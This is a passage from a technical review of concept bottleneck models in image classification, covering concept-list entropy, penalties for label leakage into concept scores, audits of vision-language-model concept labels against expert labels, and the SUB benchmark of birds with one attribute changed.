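The entropy is close to 0 when one concept stands far above the rest, and log 100, or about 4.61, when all 100 are equally strong. Tapli and colleagues either average the entropy over all images or average the similarities within each class before computing it, to see whether the list suits the classification task. They consider low entropy a sign of a good list because they assume that a good explanation singles out a few concepts.

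The table compares relevant lists against Roman law terms and random strings. It gives averages over images for two vision-language models, SAIL and CLIP.

| Concept list | ImageNet-100, SAIL | CUB, SAIL | ImageNet-100, CLIP | CUB, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 3.660 | 4.305 | 4.479 | 4.456 |
| Roman law | 4.504 | 4.491 | 4.480 | 4.422 |
| Random strings | 4.565 | 4.553 | 4.555 | 4.542 |

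With SAIL, the relevant list has the lowest entropy on both datasets. With CLIP, the lists have nearly the same entropy on ImageNet-100, and on CUB the Roman law list has lower entropy than the human-annotated bird attributes. Tapli and colleagues' own figures for CLIP, the model most bottlenecks use, therefore don't support their claim that the separation is clear across all the models they tried. Low entropy also shows only that a few scores are much higher than the rest, and these may be the wrong ones.

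The second part is a non-linear step meant to stop the label predictor from bypassing the concepts. The paper's abstract places this step between the concept scores and the classifier, but the method section describes it as a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, between two linear layers inside the concept encoder. The encoder is trained to reproduce the vision-language model's concept scores, and a linear label predictor is then trained on its output.

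With this change, the concept list does affect accuracy. On ImageNet-100, replacing relevant concepts with random strings lowered the non-linear model's accuracy from about 85% to about 60%, but hardly affected the linear version. Even with these meaningless concepts, the non-linear model stayed far above the 1% expected by chance.

This is probably because the ReLU comes before the encoder's second linear layer. That layer and the label predictor still multiply into a single matrix, so the rank argument applies again, this time to the ReLU's outputs. With enough concepts, the label predictor can use those outputs directly. The encoder learned them by predicting the concept scores, so a nonsense concept list makes them less useful, but this dependence on the list doesn't force the label predictor to use the scores for what they mean.

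The non-linear step lowered accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 87.96% to 82.27%. To recover some of the lost accuracy, the third part of CBM-Suite uses distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs. The teacher is a linear probe on the same image features. The label predictor learns from both the true labels and the probabilities the probe assigns to each class, so it can learn, for example, which wrong classes are close to the right one.

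Distillation raised the non-linear model's accuracy to 85.56%, compared with 91.30% for the probe. On Places365, distillation raised accuracy from 33.64% to 35.44%, still almost 12 points below the probe's 47.33%. These models used ResNet-50 features. With features from Perception Encoder, a newer image model, and concept scores from SigLIP, the gap on ImageNet-100 shrank to less than half a point (96.14% against 96.56%).

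Distillation changes only the label predictor, so it can't add information to the concept scores, but it can teach the predictor to exploit information that has already leaked into them. Tapli and colleagues say the distilled models need further study for this reason. Without a count of effective concepts reported alongside the accuracies, it is also hard to tell how much of the recovered accuracy a short explanation would account for.

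### f-CBM: penalising leakage

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, put a penalty on leakage into the training itself. Their model, f-CBM, takes an image and a text together, encodes both with CLIP and predicts concept scores from the combined features. For each concept, the penalty is

[(I(Ĉᵢ;Y) − I(Cᵢ;Y)) / H(Y)]²

The numerator is the task leakage defined earlier. Dividing by H(Y), the uncertainty about the label, puts the result on a common scale. Training needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the scores, so Moreau and colleagues estimate the information from smooth density curves instead of sorting the scores into bins. Because of the square, the penalty also discourages scores that carry too little information.

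Moreau and colleagues also replace the label predictor's linear layer with a single layer of a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, which passes each score through its own learned curve for each class and adds up the results. A user can still plot the curve for "athletic performance" and see that, beyond a certain point, a higher score no longer makes "Sports" more likely. The added flexibility may reduce leakage, because a model may distort its concept scores to compensate for a rigid label predictor.

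On a news dataset, the curved layer cut the error of the concept scores from 0.220 to 0.107 and task leakage from 0.208 to 0.145. Adding the penalty lowered task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075 and accuracy from 98.18% to 97.97%. It also reduced leakage between concepts, which it doesn't target.

The next table compares f-CBM with other designs that Moreau and colleagues adapted to images with text. Concept error is the root mean square error of the concept scores.

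| Model | News accuracy | News task leakage | CUB accuracy | CUB concept error | CUB task leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned CLIP without concepts | 98.5% | – | 91.3% | – | – |
| Independent bottleneck | 97.3% | 0.027 | 66.2% | 0.121 | 0.032 |
| Label-free CBM | 98.1% | 0.388 | 69.8% | 1.404 | 0.063 |
| f-CBM | 97.7% | 0.005 | 79.3% | 0.200 | 0.026 |

On news, f-CBM loses less than a point of accuracy and has very little leakage, but the task is easy, with four categories such as sports and food. On birds it loses 12 points, even though Moreau and colleagues used only 15 of the 200 species and generated the accompanying texts from the birds' annotated attributes. With a larger CLIP, f-CBM reached 85.3% on birds, compared with 95.8% without concepts, and its task leakage was 0.045, higher than the independent bottleneck's 0.025.

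The leakage scores need careful interpretation. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied the same kind of measures to a design called ECBM and found almost no leakage (0.0017 for the task and zero between concepts), because ECBM predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. f-CBM does predict from its concepts, but its training minimises nearly the same quantity that the table reports. The measure also examines one concept at a time, so it can miss a signal spread over several concept scores. Intervention gives more independent support for f-CBM, which was the only design whose accuracy on the news data kept improving as the experimenters corrected more concepts.

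The accuracy a model loses when leakage is removed depends on what the concept list leaves out. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that ordinary training trains each score to predict its concept but doesn't penalize it for carrying other information. They add a penalty that makes each score predictable from the true concept alone. To test this penalty, they left some factors relevant to the label out of the concept list and measured how much the concept scores still revealed about them.

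On MPI3D, a dataset of objects on a robot arm, an ordinary bottleneck's scores removed 28.1% of the uncertainty about the hidden factor, and the model recognised the object's shape 99.9% of the time. Under the strictest penalty, the scores removed none of that uncertainty, and accuracy fell to 24.9%. On CUB, where the remaining attributes still carry a lot of information about the species, accuracy fell only from 77.6% to 73.5%.

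*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a better result with a related penalty, which reduced leakage and raised accuracy across six bottleneck designs and three datasets, including CUB. Reducing leakage therefore doesn't always lower accuracy. It may even help a model generalise if the concepts nearly determine the label. Otherwise, the model loses the accuracy it gained from information the concepts don't capture.

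### Caption Bottleneck Models: passing only text

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of concept scores with captions. The system prompts Qwen3-VL, a generative vision-language model, to write several captions for each image, usually five, describing visible attributes such as colour, texture and shape. A program replaces class names and broader category terms with phrases like "the object". RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned as a classifier, then predicts the label from each caption, and the system averages the class scores across captions.

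This design, CaBM, does well on some datasets, reaching 96.42% on CIFAR-10, 93.68% on Food-101 and 76.92% on CUB. But it scored only 84.23% on Flowers-102, against 96.60% for LaBo, perhaps because captions omit fine differences between flowers. It also trailed CBM-Suite on CIFAR-100 (81.14% against 92.50%) and ImageNet (73.90% against 81.56%). The systems use different image models, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of using text on accuracy.

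CaBM finds its concepts after training. To find phrases in the captions that strongly affect the classifier, it masks each phrase and records how far the score for the correct class falls. It then groups similar phrases and ranks the groups. GPT-3.5 classified 92% of the resulting CUB concepts as associated with their species, compared with 86% of VLG-CBM's. When Cagliyan and colleagues used CaBM's phrases as VLG-CBM's concept list, accuracy on CUB at five effective concepts rose slightly, from 75.79% to 76.25%.

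These results suggest that the phrases are useful descriptions of the classes, but they are weaker evidence of how CaBM reaches a particular answer. In a linear bottleneck, the concepts' contributions add up to the class score. In CaBM, RoBERTa combines all the words of a caption in many non-linear layers, so the effects of masking separate phrases need not add up to the class score. CaBM also can't explain an existing image classifier.

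Cagliyan and colleagues also tested whether people could correct the model by editing captions. For the 20 most frequently misclassified classes in each dataset, they inserted the top-ranked phrase for the true class into each caption. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 55.5% on CUB, with similar gains on two other datasets. However, they used the correct label to choose each phrase, and the ranking favours phrases that raise that label's score. The test shows that the classifier responds to such phrases, but not that a person who saw only the image would know which one to add.

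The paper calls its architecture "leakage-free by construction". The design does close one important route for leakage. The classifier never receives pixels or image features, and its errors never change the captioning model, so training can't make the captioning model encode the label in small numerical differences.

The captions can still leak information about the class beyond the properties they name. If Qwen3-VL recognises a cardinal, it may describe a typical cardinal, including a crest that the photograph doesn't show. The program deletes the word "cardinal", but the description still identifies the species. Captions for different classes might also differ in length, word order or level of detail, and RoBERTa can use any regular difference.

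Separate training has not eliminated leakage in other models. Moreau and colleagues tested independent bottlenecks, in which the label predictor also had no influence on the concept scores, and still measured task leakage of 0.032 on CUB with the smaller CLIP. Cagliyan and colleagues report no leakage measurement for CaBM, and the milder term they use at one point, "leakage-resistant", fits the evidence better. A direct test would be to compare the captions with the photographs, remove every false or unverifiable detail, have another model reword what remains, and retrain the classifier on the result. Any drop in accuracy would give a rough upper limit on how much of CaBM's accuracy came from invented details and habits of wording.

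## Checking machine-supplied concepts against expert labels

Checking whether a machine's concepts are right requires images that people have already labelled. Debole and colleagues used three such datasets to audit the main VLM-supervised bottlenecks, first in a 2025 preprint and then in a 2026 journal article.

Shapes3d contains computer renderings of a solid object in a coloured room. Its 42 concepts cover the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size and shape. The task is to say whether the object is a red pill. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, with 39 concepts such as "bangs" and "wearing lipstick". The task is to predict the person's recorded gender. The third dataset, CUB, has 112 bird attributes.

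The audit compares five models. One is an ordinary bottleneck trained on the true concept labels. LaBo and the label-free CBM get their concepts from CLIP, and VLG-CBM gets them from Grounding DINO. The fifth is a simple baseline trained on yes-or-no answers from LLaVA-Phi3, a small generative VLM, about every concept in every training image. All five used the dataset's own concept list, so each score had a true value to compare it with.

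### The quality of the labels

Debole and colleagues first compared the VLMs' labels with the true ones. Precision is the share of a VLM's "yes" labels that are right, and recall is the share of true "yes" labels that the VLM finds. The table gives precision, then recall, each averaged over concepts.

| Source of labels | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.58 |
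| Grounding DINO | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.97, 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.66 |

Debole and colleagues gave CLIP an advantage by using true labels to find the best cut-off between "yes" and "no" for each concept. All three models did badly on Shapes3d, which has the simplest images. Their training data must have included red objects and cubes, so Debole and colleagues suspect that the synthetic renderings were too unlike the photographs in that data.

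Grounding DINO's excellent result on CUB may not come from the photographs alone. The audit uses the same number of bird attributes as Koh and colleagues did in 2020, so its true labels are probably the same species-wide ones, which don't always match what a photograph shows. A detector that relied only on the photograph would have difficulty agreeing with them so closely. If the audit kept VLG-CBM's original practice of searching each image only for the concepts listed for its class, few false "yes" labels were possible on CUB.

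Debole and colleagues told LLaVA the image's class before asking about the concept, as the prompt printed in their preprint shows. On CelebA, the class is the person's gender, so LLaVA could answer a question about a moustache partly from that.

### Four measures of concept quality

Accuracy is a poor measure for rare concepts, since a model that always answers "no" to "goatee" is usually right. The audit instead reports the area under the ROC curve (AUC), averaged over concepts. For a single concept, AUC is the probability that a random image with the concept gets a higher score than a random image without it. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing.

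Many of the audit's values are below 0.5, the value for guessing, but the scores probably do not rank images worse than guessing does. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) tested the same designs on the same datasets and found an AUC of 0.72 for the label-free CBM on Shapes3d, where the audit has 0.31. Rescaling AUC so that guessing scores 0 would not explain the difference, because it would turn 0.72 into 0.44, not 0.31.

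The audit describes its measure as an ordinary ROC area, but its numbers would make more sense as areas under a precision-recall curve. If this conjecture is right, random guessing would score about the share of images that have the concept, which averages 14% on Shapes3d, 22% on CelebA and 20% on CUB. A score of 0.31 therefore does not necessarily mean "worse than chance", and the values are still useful for comparing models on the same dataset.

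The second measure, LEAK, tests whether predicted concepts reveal more about the label than true concepts do. It sorts the k concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. For each number ℓ from 1 to k, it trains one linear classifier on the first ℓ predicted concepts and another on the first ℓ true concepts. It compares their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1:

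gap_ℓ = F1(predicted, ℓ) − F1(true, ℓ)

LEAK = Σ max(gap_ℓ, 0) / (k · Z)

Z is 1 minus the average F1 of the true concepts, so LEAK can't exceed 1. Suppose there are three concepts, with F1 scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 for the true values and 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85 for the predicted ones. The gaps are 0.3, 0.2 and −0.05, and the negative one counts as zero. The average gap is 0.167, Z is 0.367, and LEAK is 0.45.

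Because each classifier uses several scores together, LEAK can detect a signal spread over many concepts, which the one-concept measures described earlier can miss. In a simulation with 16 concepts, LEAK was at most 0.02 for random or merely noisy scores and between 0.58 and 0.96 for scores that contained the label. But a model that predicts labels badly will also have a low LEAK, even if its concepts are poor.

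The other two measures concern mixing between concepts. Debole and colleagues train a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict each true concept j from all the predicted scores. Rᵢⱼ is the share of the trees' decisions that use score i. Dividing each row by its sum gives Pᵢⱼ, and the disentanglement of score i is

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_k Pᵢⱼ

A score's disentanglement is 1 if the score helps to predict only one true concept and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. The overall figure is an average that gives more weight to the scores the trees use most. A score can have a disentanglement of 1 even if it predicts a different concept from the one it is named after, so disentanglement has to be read together with concept AUC.

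Some concepts, such as make-up and lipstick, occur together in reality, which can lower disentanglement even for a good model. To account for this, the impurity score uses a second set of forests, trained to predict the true concepts from the true concepts. These forests give a matrix R* of the links that exist in the data, and the score is (2/k) · Σᵢⱼ (Rᵢⱼ − R*ᵢⱼ)². A score of 0 means that the predicted concepts have the same links as the true ones.

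### Good labels from poor concepts

The table gives the audit's results, averaged over five training runs. The "ROC area" column adds the AUC values from *Concepts Worth Having*, which did not include the LLaVA baseline.

| Dataset and model | Label F1 | Concept AUC (audit) | ROC area | LEAK | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d, expert labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
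| Shapes3d, LLaVA baseline | 0.54 | 0.17 | – | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Shapes3d, LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Shapes3d, label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Shapes3d, VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| CelebA, expert labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| CelebA, LLaVA baseline | 0.95 | 0.51 | – | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| CelebA, LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
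| CelebA, label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| CelebA, VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| CUB, expert labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| CUB, LLaVA baseline | 0.66 | 0.43 | – | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CUB, LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| CUB, label-free CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| CUB, VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

The contrast is clearest on Shapes3d, where only two concepts matter for the label, "red object" and "pill shaped object". The label-free CBM identifies red pills almost as well as the expert-labelled bottleneck does, but its concept scores carry little information about the object's shape. Its score for "green object" also responds to green and lime floors and walls. A user reading the explanation would see sensible concept names with scores that mean something else.

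On CelebA, every machine-supervised model predicts gender at least as well as the expert-labelled one, though its concepts are much worse. Even with all 39 concepts included, gender is easier to predict from the predicted scores than from the true labels, so the scores must contain information that the labels don't. The LLaVA baseline's LEAK is close to the maximum, probably in part because the question stated each person's gender, which could have influenced LLaVA's answers.

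Expert labels don't prevent leakage either. The expert-labelled bottleneck has a LEAK of 0.41 on CelebA, and "big lips" and "bald" contribute most. Part of this leakage may be harmless, because a score can record how bald someone is while the true label only records yes or no.

VLG-CBM does much better on CUB than the other machine-supervised models, with a concept AUC of 0.79 and disentanglement of 0.60. It also has the lowest impurity among them, 0.10 against 0.15 or 0.16. Debole and colleagues attribute this to Grounding DINO's accurate labels. But if those labels depend partly on the image's class, VLG-CBM may have learned to recognise the species and infer the attributes from it, and the audit's measures can't distinguish this from recognising the attributes directly. The low LEAK values on CUB are also weak evidence of clean concepts, because the true attributes nearly determine the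 species and the predicted ones can hardly predict it better.

In the article's analysis of 75 trained models, concept AUC had a rank correlation of 0.86 with disentanglement and −0.76 with impurity. For these two measures, the results contradict the statement in the journal's abstract that concept accuracy and concept quality "are not strongly correlated". The connection between label accuracy and concept quality was weaker, and its sign changed between datasets. Models with higher label accuracy tended to have better concepts on Shapes3d and worse ones on CelebA.

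### How far the audit reaches

Using the same concept list for every model makes the comparison fair but puts some designs at a disadvantage. The audit used 112 concepts on CUB, whereas the original label-free CBM had 370, VLG-CBM had 723 and LaBo had at least 2,000. Debole and colleagues suggest that longer lists let through more information about the label, as expected from the argument about random concepts. Another likely cause of LaBo's label F1 of 0.27 is that it was the only model in the CUB comparison without an image network already trained on birds.

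The choice of VLMs is a larger limitation. Debole and colleagues left out bigger models such as Llama-vision 3.2 because they required too much computing, and LLaVA-Phi3 is far weaker than the generative models of late 2026. The label quality in the audit therefore doesn't indicate what a current model could achieve. The gap between label accuracy and concept quality should last longer, because it comes from training a flexible label predictor on imperfect scores.

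Schmalwasser and colleagues (June 2026) tested a newer source of labels, DINOv3. On the synthetic Elements pictures, a label-free CBM trained on DINOv3's labels predicted 58% of the concepts correctly, compared with 56% for one trained on CLIP's. With the correct rule for turning concepts into classes, the DINOv3-trained model classified 78% of pictures correctly, compared with 54% for the CLIP-trained one. With its own learned label predictor, the DINOv3-trained model classified every picture correctly, so the newer labels narrowed the gap between the learned predictor and the correct rule but did not close it.

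### Why consistent errors do the damage

Schmalwasser and colleagues also worked out when a concept layer can survive wrong labels. Let c(x) be the true concept labels for image x, c̃(x) the machine's labels, ĉ(x) the layer's predictions and φ(x) the image features. With the usual losses, training on the machine's labels ends when the remaining errors have no linear relation to the features, which means that the average of (ĉ − c̃)φᵀ is zero. To see whether true labels would pull the layer elsewhere, replace c̃ with c and split the result:

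E[(ĉ − c)φᵀ] = E[(ĉ − c̃)φᵀ] + E[(c̃ − c)φᵀ] = E[(c̃ − c)φᵀ]

The layer is therefore the best one for the true labels only if the labelling errors, c̃ − c, are zero or unrelated to the features. A VLM that reports a boat whenever it detects water makes errors that correlate with the features for water, and the layer learns those errors.

Flipping a random quarter of the labels does little harm, although it does not meet the condition exactly. It moves the expected label from 1 to 0.75 and from 0 to 0.25, so the scores are closer together but keep their order. This explains why the layer trained with 25% random errors still got 98% of the concepts right.

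The study proposes ranking labellers by the average correlation between their labelling errors and the features. On Elements, this was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, which makes Grounding DINO the best choice. But with the correct rule, the model trained on Grounding DINO's labels did worst of the three, and the one trained on DINOv3's did best. The correlation doesn't account for the number of errors, so it isn't enough to rank labellers by itself.

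The Grounding DINO result also shows why plain accuracy was not used in the audit. The layer trained on Grounding DINO's labels had 85% concept accuracy, probably because most concepts are absent from any one picture, so a layer that rarely detects anything is usually right.

Human labels can also fail if they were made for different images. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a post-hoc CBM's concept layer on abstract patterns with attributes such as striped and red. The layer was 98% accurate on the patterns but 77% accurate on Elements. Applying the correct rule gave 21% accuracy, while the learned label predictor reached 100%.

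This kind of failure can be predicted without concept labels for the new images. The method trains a classifier to distinguish the two sets of images by their features. If the classifier's error rate is ε, the estimated distance between the sets is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it is always right. Across pairs of image sets from Elements, this distance had a correlation above 0.9 with the concept layer's actual error on the new set. The method assumes that the concept means the same thing in both sets.

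### Adding a few human labels

Two studies tried to correct machine-supplied concepts by having people label some of the images. Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that CLIP tends to assign a bird's main colour to all its parts, so a mostly red bird also gets high scores for a red wing and a red crown. They added a small trainable layer on top of CLIP's concept scores. One part of the training objective compares the scores with human labels where these exist. Another, the contrastive loss, makes the scores more similar for images of the same class and less similar for images of different classes, which extends the effect of the human labels to unlabelled images.

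| Dataset | Labelled images per class | Concept accuracy, before and after | Class accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 9 | 24.4%, 63.5% | 75.8%, 81.5% |
| RIVAL (objects and animals) | 8 | 58.9%, 77.5% | 95.6%, 98.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 10 | 49.0%, 81.1% | 90.1%, 93.2% |

Nine images per species make up 30% of the available concept labels on CUB. The contrastive loss also rewards the model for giving all birds of a species the same concept scores, whether or not a photograph shows the feature. Some of the gain in concept accuracy may therefore come from better species recognition.

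Repairing the concept scores did not help the model distinguish species that the concept list could not separate. The repaired model misclassified 27 of 30 California gulls, often as western gulls, because the two species had nearly identical concept scores. Selvaraj and colleagues added 128 phrases from LaBo for four easily confused species, which cut the errors on California gulls to 14. They used unrepaired CLIP scores for these phrases, so the extra accuracy relies on the kind of score they had set out to fix.

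*Concepts Worth Having* needs fewer labels. Its model, VH-CBM, ignores what the VLM reports about each concept and uses only the positions of images in the VLM's feature space. For each concept, a Gaussian process estimates the value for a new image from the expert-labelled images near it. The similarity of two images with feature vectors z and z′ is

K(z, z′) = α² exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ρ²)

Here α sets the overall scale and ρ sets how quickly the similarity falls with distance. The estimate becomes less certain far from any labelled image, and the method uses this uncertainty to choose which concepts an expert should label next. Debole and colleagues started with 40 labelled images and added 60 at a time until they had 340. The table compares concept F1 for the version built on CLIP.

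| Dataset | Best VLM-supervised bottleneck | Ordinary bottleneck, 340 images | VH-CBM, 340 images | Ordinary bottleneck, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Derma (skin lesions) | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| CUB | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

On three of the four datasets, even an ordinary bottleneck trained on 340 labelled images had better concepts than any of the VLM-supervised designs. VH-CBM improved on both. Its probabilities were also well calibrated, meaning that concepts given a probability of 80% were present about 80% of the time. Its calibration error was between 0.02 and 0.04, compared with 0.14 to 0.89 for the VLM-supervised models.

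When Debole and colleagues replaced CLIP's image features with DINOv3's, a linear probe trained on the same number of labels did about as well as the Gaussian process on CelebA and Derma, so the Gaussian process is not always responsible for the gain. This version also uses no text, so good image features and a few hundred expert labels can be enough without a language model.

Concepts on CelebA remained mixed. Disentanglement was 0.40 for the CLIP version, compared with 0.75 for the bottleneck trained on all the labels. The skin-lesion result is also less relevant to medical explanations than it appears, because Derma's seven "concepts" are lesion types and the label is whether the lesion is benign or malignant. An expert who supplies the concept has therefore already made the diagnosis.

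## Birds with one feature changed

A concept detector that infers a bird's attributes from its species can agree with the expert labels on ordinary CUB photographs as well as one that detects the attributes in the image. Researchers need birds with unusual combinations of attributes, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown, to tell the two detectors apart.

In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) generated 38,400 pictures, each showing one of 33 CUB species with one attribute replaced. The 32 replacement attributes are 27 colours, four patterns and one bill shape. The species and attributes form 768 pairings, with 50 pictures of each.

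### How species recognition can pass for seeing the feature

CUB gives every bird of a species the same attribute labels, so training does not favour a detector that responds to the crown over one that identifies the species and infers the crown colour from it. Training may even favour the second detector, because features that identify the species reduce the error on all 112 attributes at once.

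Testing on photographs of the same species doesn't reveal the difference. Suppose the table-based detector names 75% of test birds correctly and confuses the rest with similar species that share 80% of their attribute labels. Its concept accuracy is then 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 95%, about what real bottlenecks achieve on CUB. But for a blue jay with a yellow crown, it predicts a blue crown and no yellow one.

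### Generating and checking the pictures

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step, guided by a text prompt. When Bader and colleagues prompted one such model, FLUX.1-dev, for a blue jay with a yellow crown, it produced an ordinary blue jay. Their solution, Tied Diffusion Guidance, generates two pictures in parallel from the same noise, each with its own prompt. For a European goldfinch with a black crown, one prompt describes that bird in full and the other describes only a bird with a black crown, which is easier for the model to draw.

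At each step, the model predicts the noise to remove from the two pictures, ε_R for the goldfinch and ε_G for the guide bird. The method then compares the predictions element by element. Element i of the goldfinch's prediction becomes

(ε_R,i + ε_G,i) / 2 if the difference |ε_R,i − ε_G,i| is among the smallest fraction η of all differences, and stays ε_R,i otherwise.

The guide picture gets the same treatment. At first η is 1, so the two pictures develop identically. It then falls according to

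η = ((t − t_min) / (t_max − t_min))¹⁰

where t runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the finished picture. For colours, t_max is 0.9 and t_min is 0.2, so η is 0.21 at t = 0.8 and only 0.03 at t = 0.7. The guide therefore influences the early, coarse stages, and the goldfinch's own prompt controls the detail. Bader and colleagues discard the guide picture at the end. Patterns and shapes need a more specific guide, such as a brown thrasher for a spotted breast or a hummingbird for a needle-shaped bill.

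The method often fails, so the quality of the benchmark depends heavily on filtering. Bader and colleagues started with 33 species that FLUX could draw reliably and 45 attributes that InternVL-2.5, a generative VLM, could identify in CUB photographs. They generated 500 pictures for each pairing, discarded those in which InternVL chose the wrong attribute, and kept the 50 it was most confident about. If fewer than 50 pictures passed, they dropped the pairing.

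Four volunteers then checked 40 pictures per attribute. Bader and colleagues removed any attribute that the volunteers found clearly present in less than 90% of its pictures, along with pairings that had other faults, which left 32 attributes. Seventeen of these are also on the usual list of 112 bird attributes, and the volunteers' average rating for them was 98.9%. By comparison, when CUB's species-wide labels list one of these attributes as present, the annotator of the individual photograph agrees 57.5% of the time.

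### Results for concept bottlenecks

The benchmark has two scores. S+ is the share of pictures in which a model reports the new attribute as present. S− is the share in which it reports the removed attribute as absent. Random guessing gives 50% on both. A model that always answers "absent" gets 0% on S+ and 100% on S−, while one that recognises the species and reports its usual attributes gets 0% on both.

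The table also gives the average of the two scores. The independent and joint bottlenecks are the designs from 2020. The concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept as a vector instead of a single number.

| Model and training labels | S+ | S− | Average | Concept accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 95.4% | 82.5% |
| Independent bottleneck, species-wide labels | 40.8% | 51.6% | 46.2% | 96.7% |
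| Joint bottleneck, species-wide labels | 34.3% | 54.0% | 44.2% | 96.9% |
| One network per concept, species-wide labels | 0.4% | 100.0% | 50.2% | 79.4% |
| CEM, species-wide labels | 45.7% | 87.2% | 66.5% | 81.3% |
| Independent bottleneck, labels for each photograph | 32.8% | 73.6% | 53.2% | 85.3% |
| Joint bottleneck, labels for each photograph | 27.1% | 67.1% | 47.1% | 86.0% |

The CEM has the highest S+, at 45.7%, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing. The two models with almost 97% concept accuracy on ordinary photographs detect the new attribute even less often. People's concept accuracy on CUB is lower because it measures how often the annotation of a single photograph matches the majority label for its species.

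Alshami and colleagues later tested six designs, all trained on human concept labels. S+ ranged from 28% to 34% and S− from 50% to 61%, although five of the six reached 95% or 96% concept accuracy on CUB. Their CEM scored only 32.6% on S+ and 52.3% on S−, so CEM's advantage in the original test may have depended on how it was trained.

### The bias towards "absent"

An S+ below 50% is weaker evidence than it seems. Most attributes are absent from most birds, so a detector that can't distinguish present from absent attributes will usually predict "absent". The networks trained on one concept each are an extreme case, with an S+ near zero and a perfect S−. Bader and colleagues acknowledge that some of their models may tend to predict "absent".

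Averaging the two scores helps separate this bias from species recognition. A model that always gives the same answer averages 50%, and an average below 50% means that the model reports the removed attribute more often than the new one. The independent bottleneck reported the removed attribute in 48.4% of pictures and the new one in 40.8%. All six models that Alshami and colleagues tested also reported the removed attribute more often. Inferring attributes from the species would explain this difference, whereas a general bias towards "absent" would only lower both rates. The comparison is imperfect because a model may report some attributes more readily than others, regardless of the bird.

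The models also don't behave like a perfect species table, which would score 0% on both measures. They may partly detect the new feature, or the change may make the bird look more like another species, whose attributes the model then outputs. Bader and colleagues favour the second explanation, but S+ and S− can't distinguish between the two.

Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues (2026), in *What You See Is What You Certify*, checked whether a detector scored the new attribute higher than the species' usual attribute for the same feature. For a jay with a yellow crown, they compared the scores for "yellow crown" and "blue crown". This comparison needs no cut-off between "present" and "absent". They also ran it on real photographs of the species, where the usual attribute should normally score higher.

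The tests covered three detectors trained on species-level labels. One takes the whole image as input, another takes separate crops of five body regions, and the third, APN-lite, learns a visual prototype for each attribute.

| Detector | S+ with a fixed cut-off | New attribute scores higher, SUB | New attribute scores higher, real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 20.0% | 44.4% | 15.8% |
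| Separate body regions | 30.1% | 55.9% | 13.9% |
| APN-lite | 35.6% | 60.1% | 31.6% |

The detectors often responded to the new attribute but scored it below the cut-off. The whole-image detector reported the new attribute in only 20.0% of pictures but ranked it above the usual one in 44.4%, far more often than on real photographs. It therefore responds to the change, though it ranks the usual attribute higher in more than half of the pictures. APN-lite has the highest rate on SUB, but it also often ranks the wrong attribute higher on real photographs. The detector with separate body regions has the largest difference between the two sets, 42 percentage points.

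Its advantage over the whole-image detector comes from features outside the head, where it picked the new attribute in 71.9% of pictures, against 52.5%. On the head, both rates were about 33%. A single crop covers the whole head, so the detector can still infer one head feature from another. When Ngo and colleagues divided the head into five smaller regions, the rate rose to 42.0%, but the detector still picked a new eye colour only 1.7% of the time.

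Training with labels for each photograph instead of each species also raised the rate across all regions, from 55.9% to 62.8% for the separate regions and from 44.4% to 52.3% for the whole image. This would be expected if species-wide labels encourage detectors to rely on the species.

### Testing CLIP and similar models directly

Bader and colleagues also tested models that match images with text. These models can't easily classify a feature as present or absent, so the researchers used each one to compare the image with all the options for a feature, such as every crown colour, plus "none", and counted the most similar option as present. Random guessing with this method gives an S+ of 9.3% and an S− of 90.7%, so the results aren't directly comparable with those for the bottlenecks.

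| Model | S+ | S− |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.4% | 97.3% |
| CLIP, smaller version | 39.2% | 73.1% |
| CLIP, larger version | 45.5% | 73.2% |
| SigLIP, larger version | 45.7% | 81.7% |
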